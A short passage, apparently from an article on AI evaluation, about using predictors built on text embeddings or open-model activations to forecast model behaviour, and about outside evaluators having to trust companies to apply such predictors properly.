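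For closed models, Wakamatsu and colleagues recommend predictors that use text embeddings. A predictor could also use an open model's activations. An outside evaluator could also send prompts to the company and ask for the forecasts, but would have to trust that the company had trained and applied the predictor properly.
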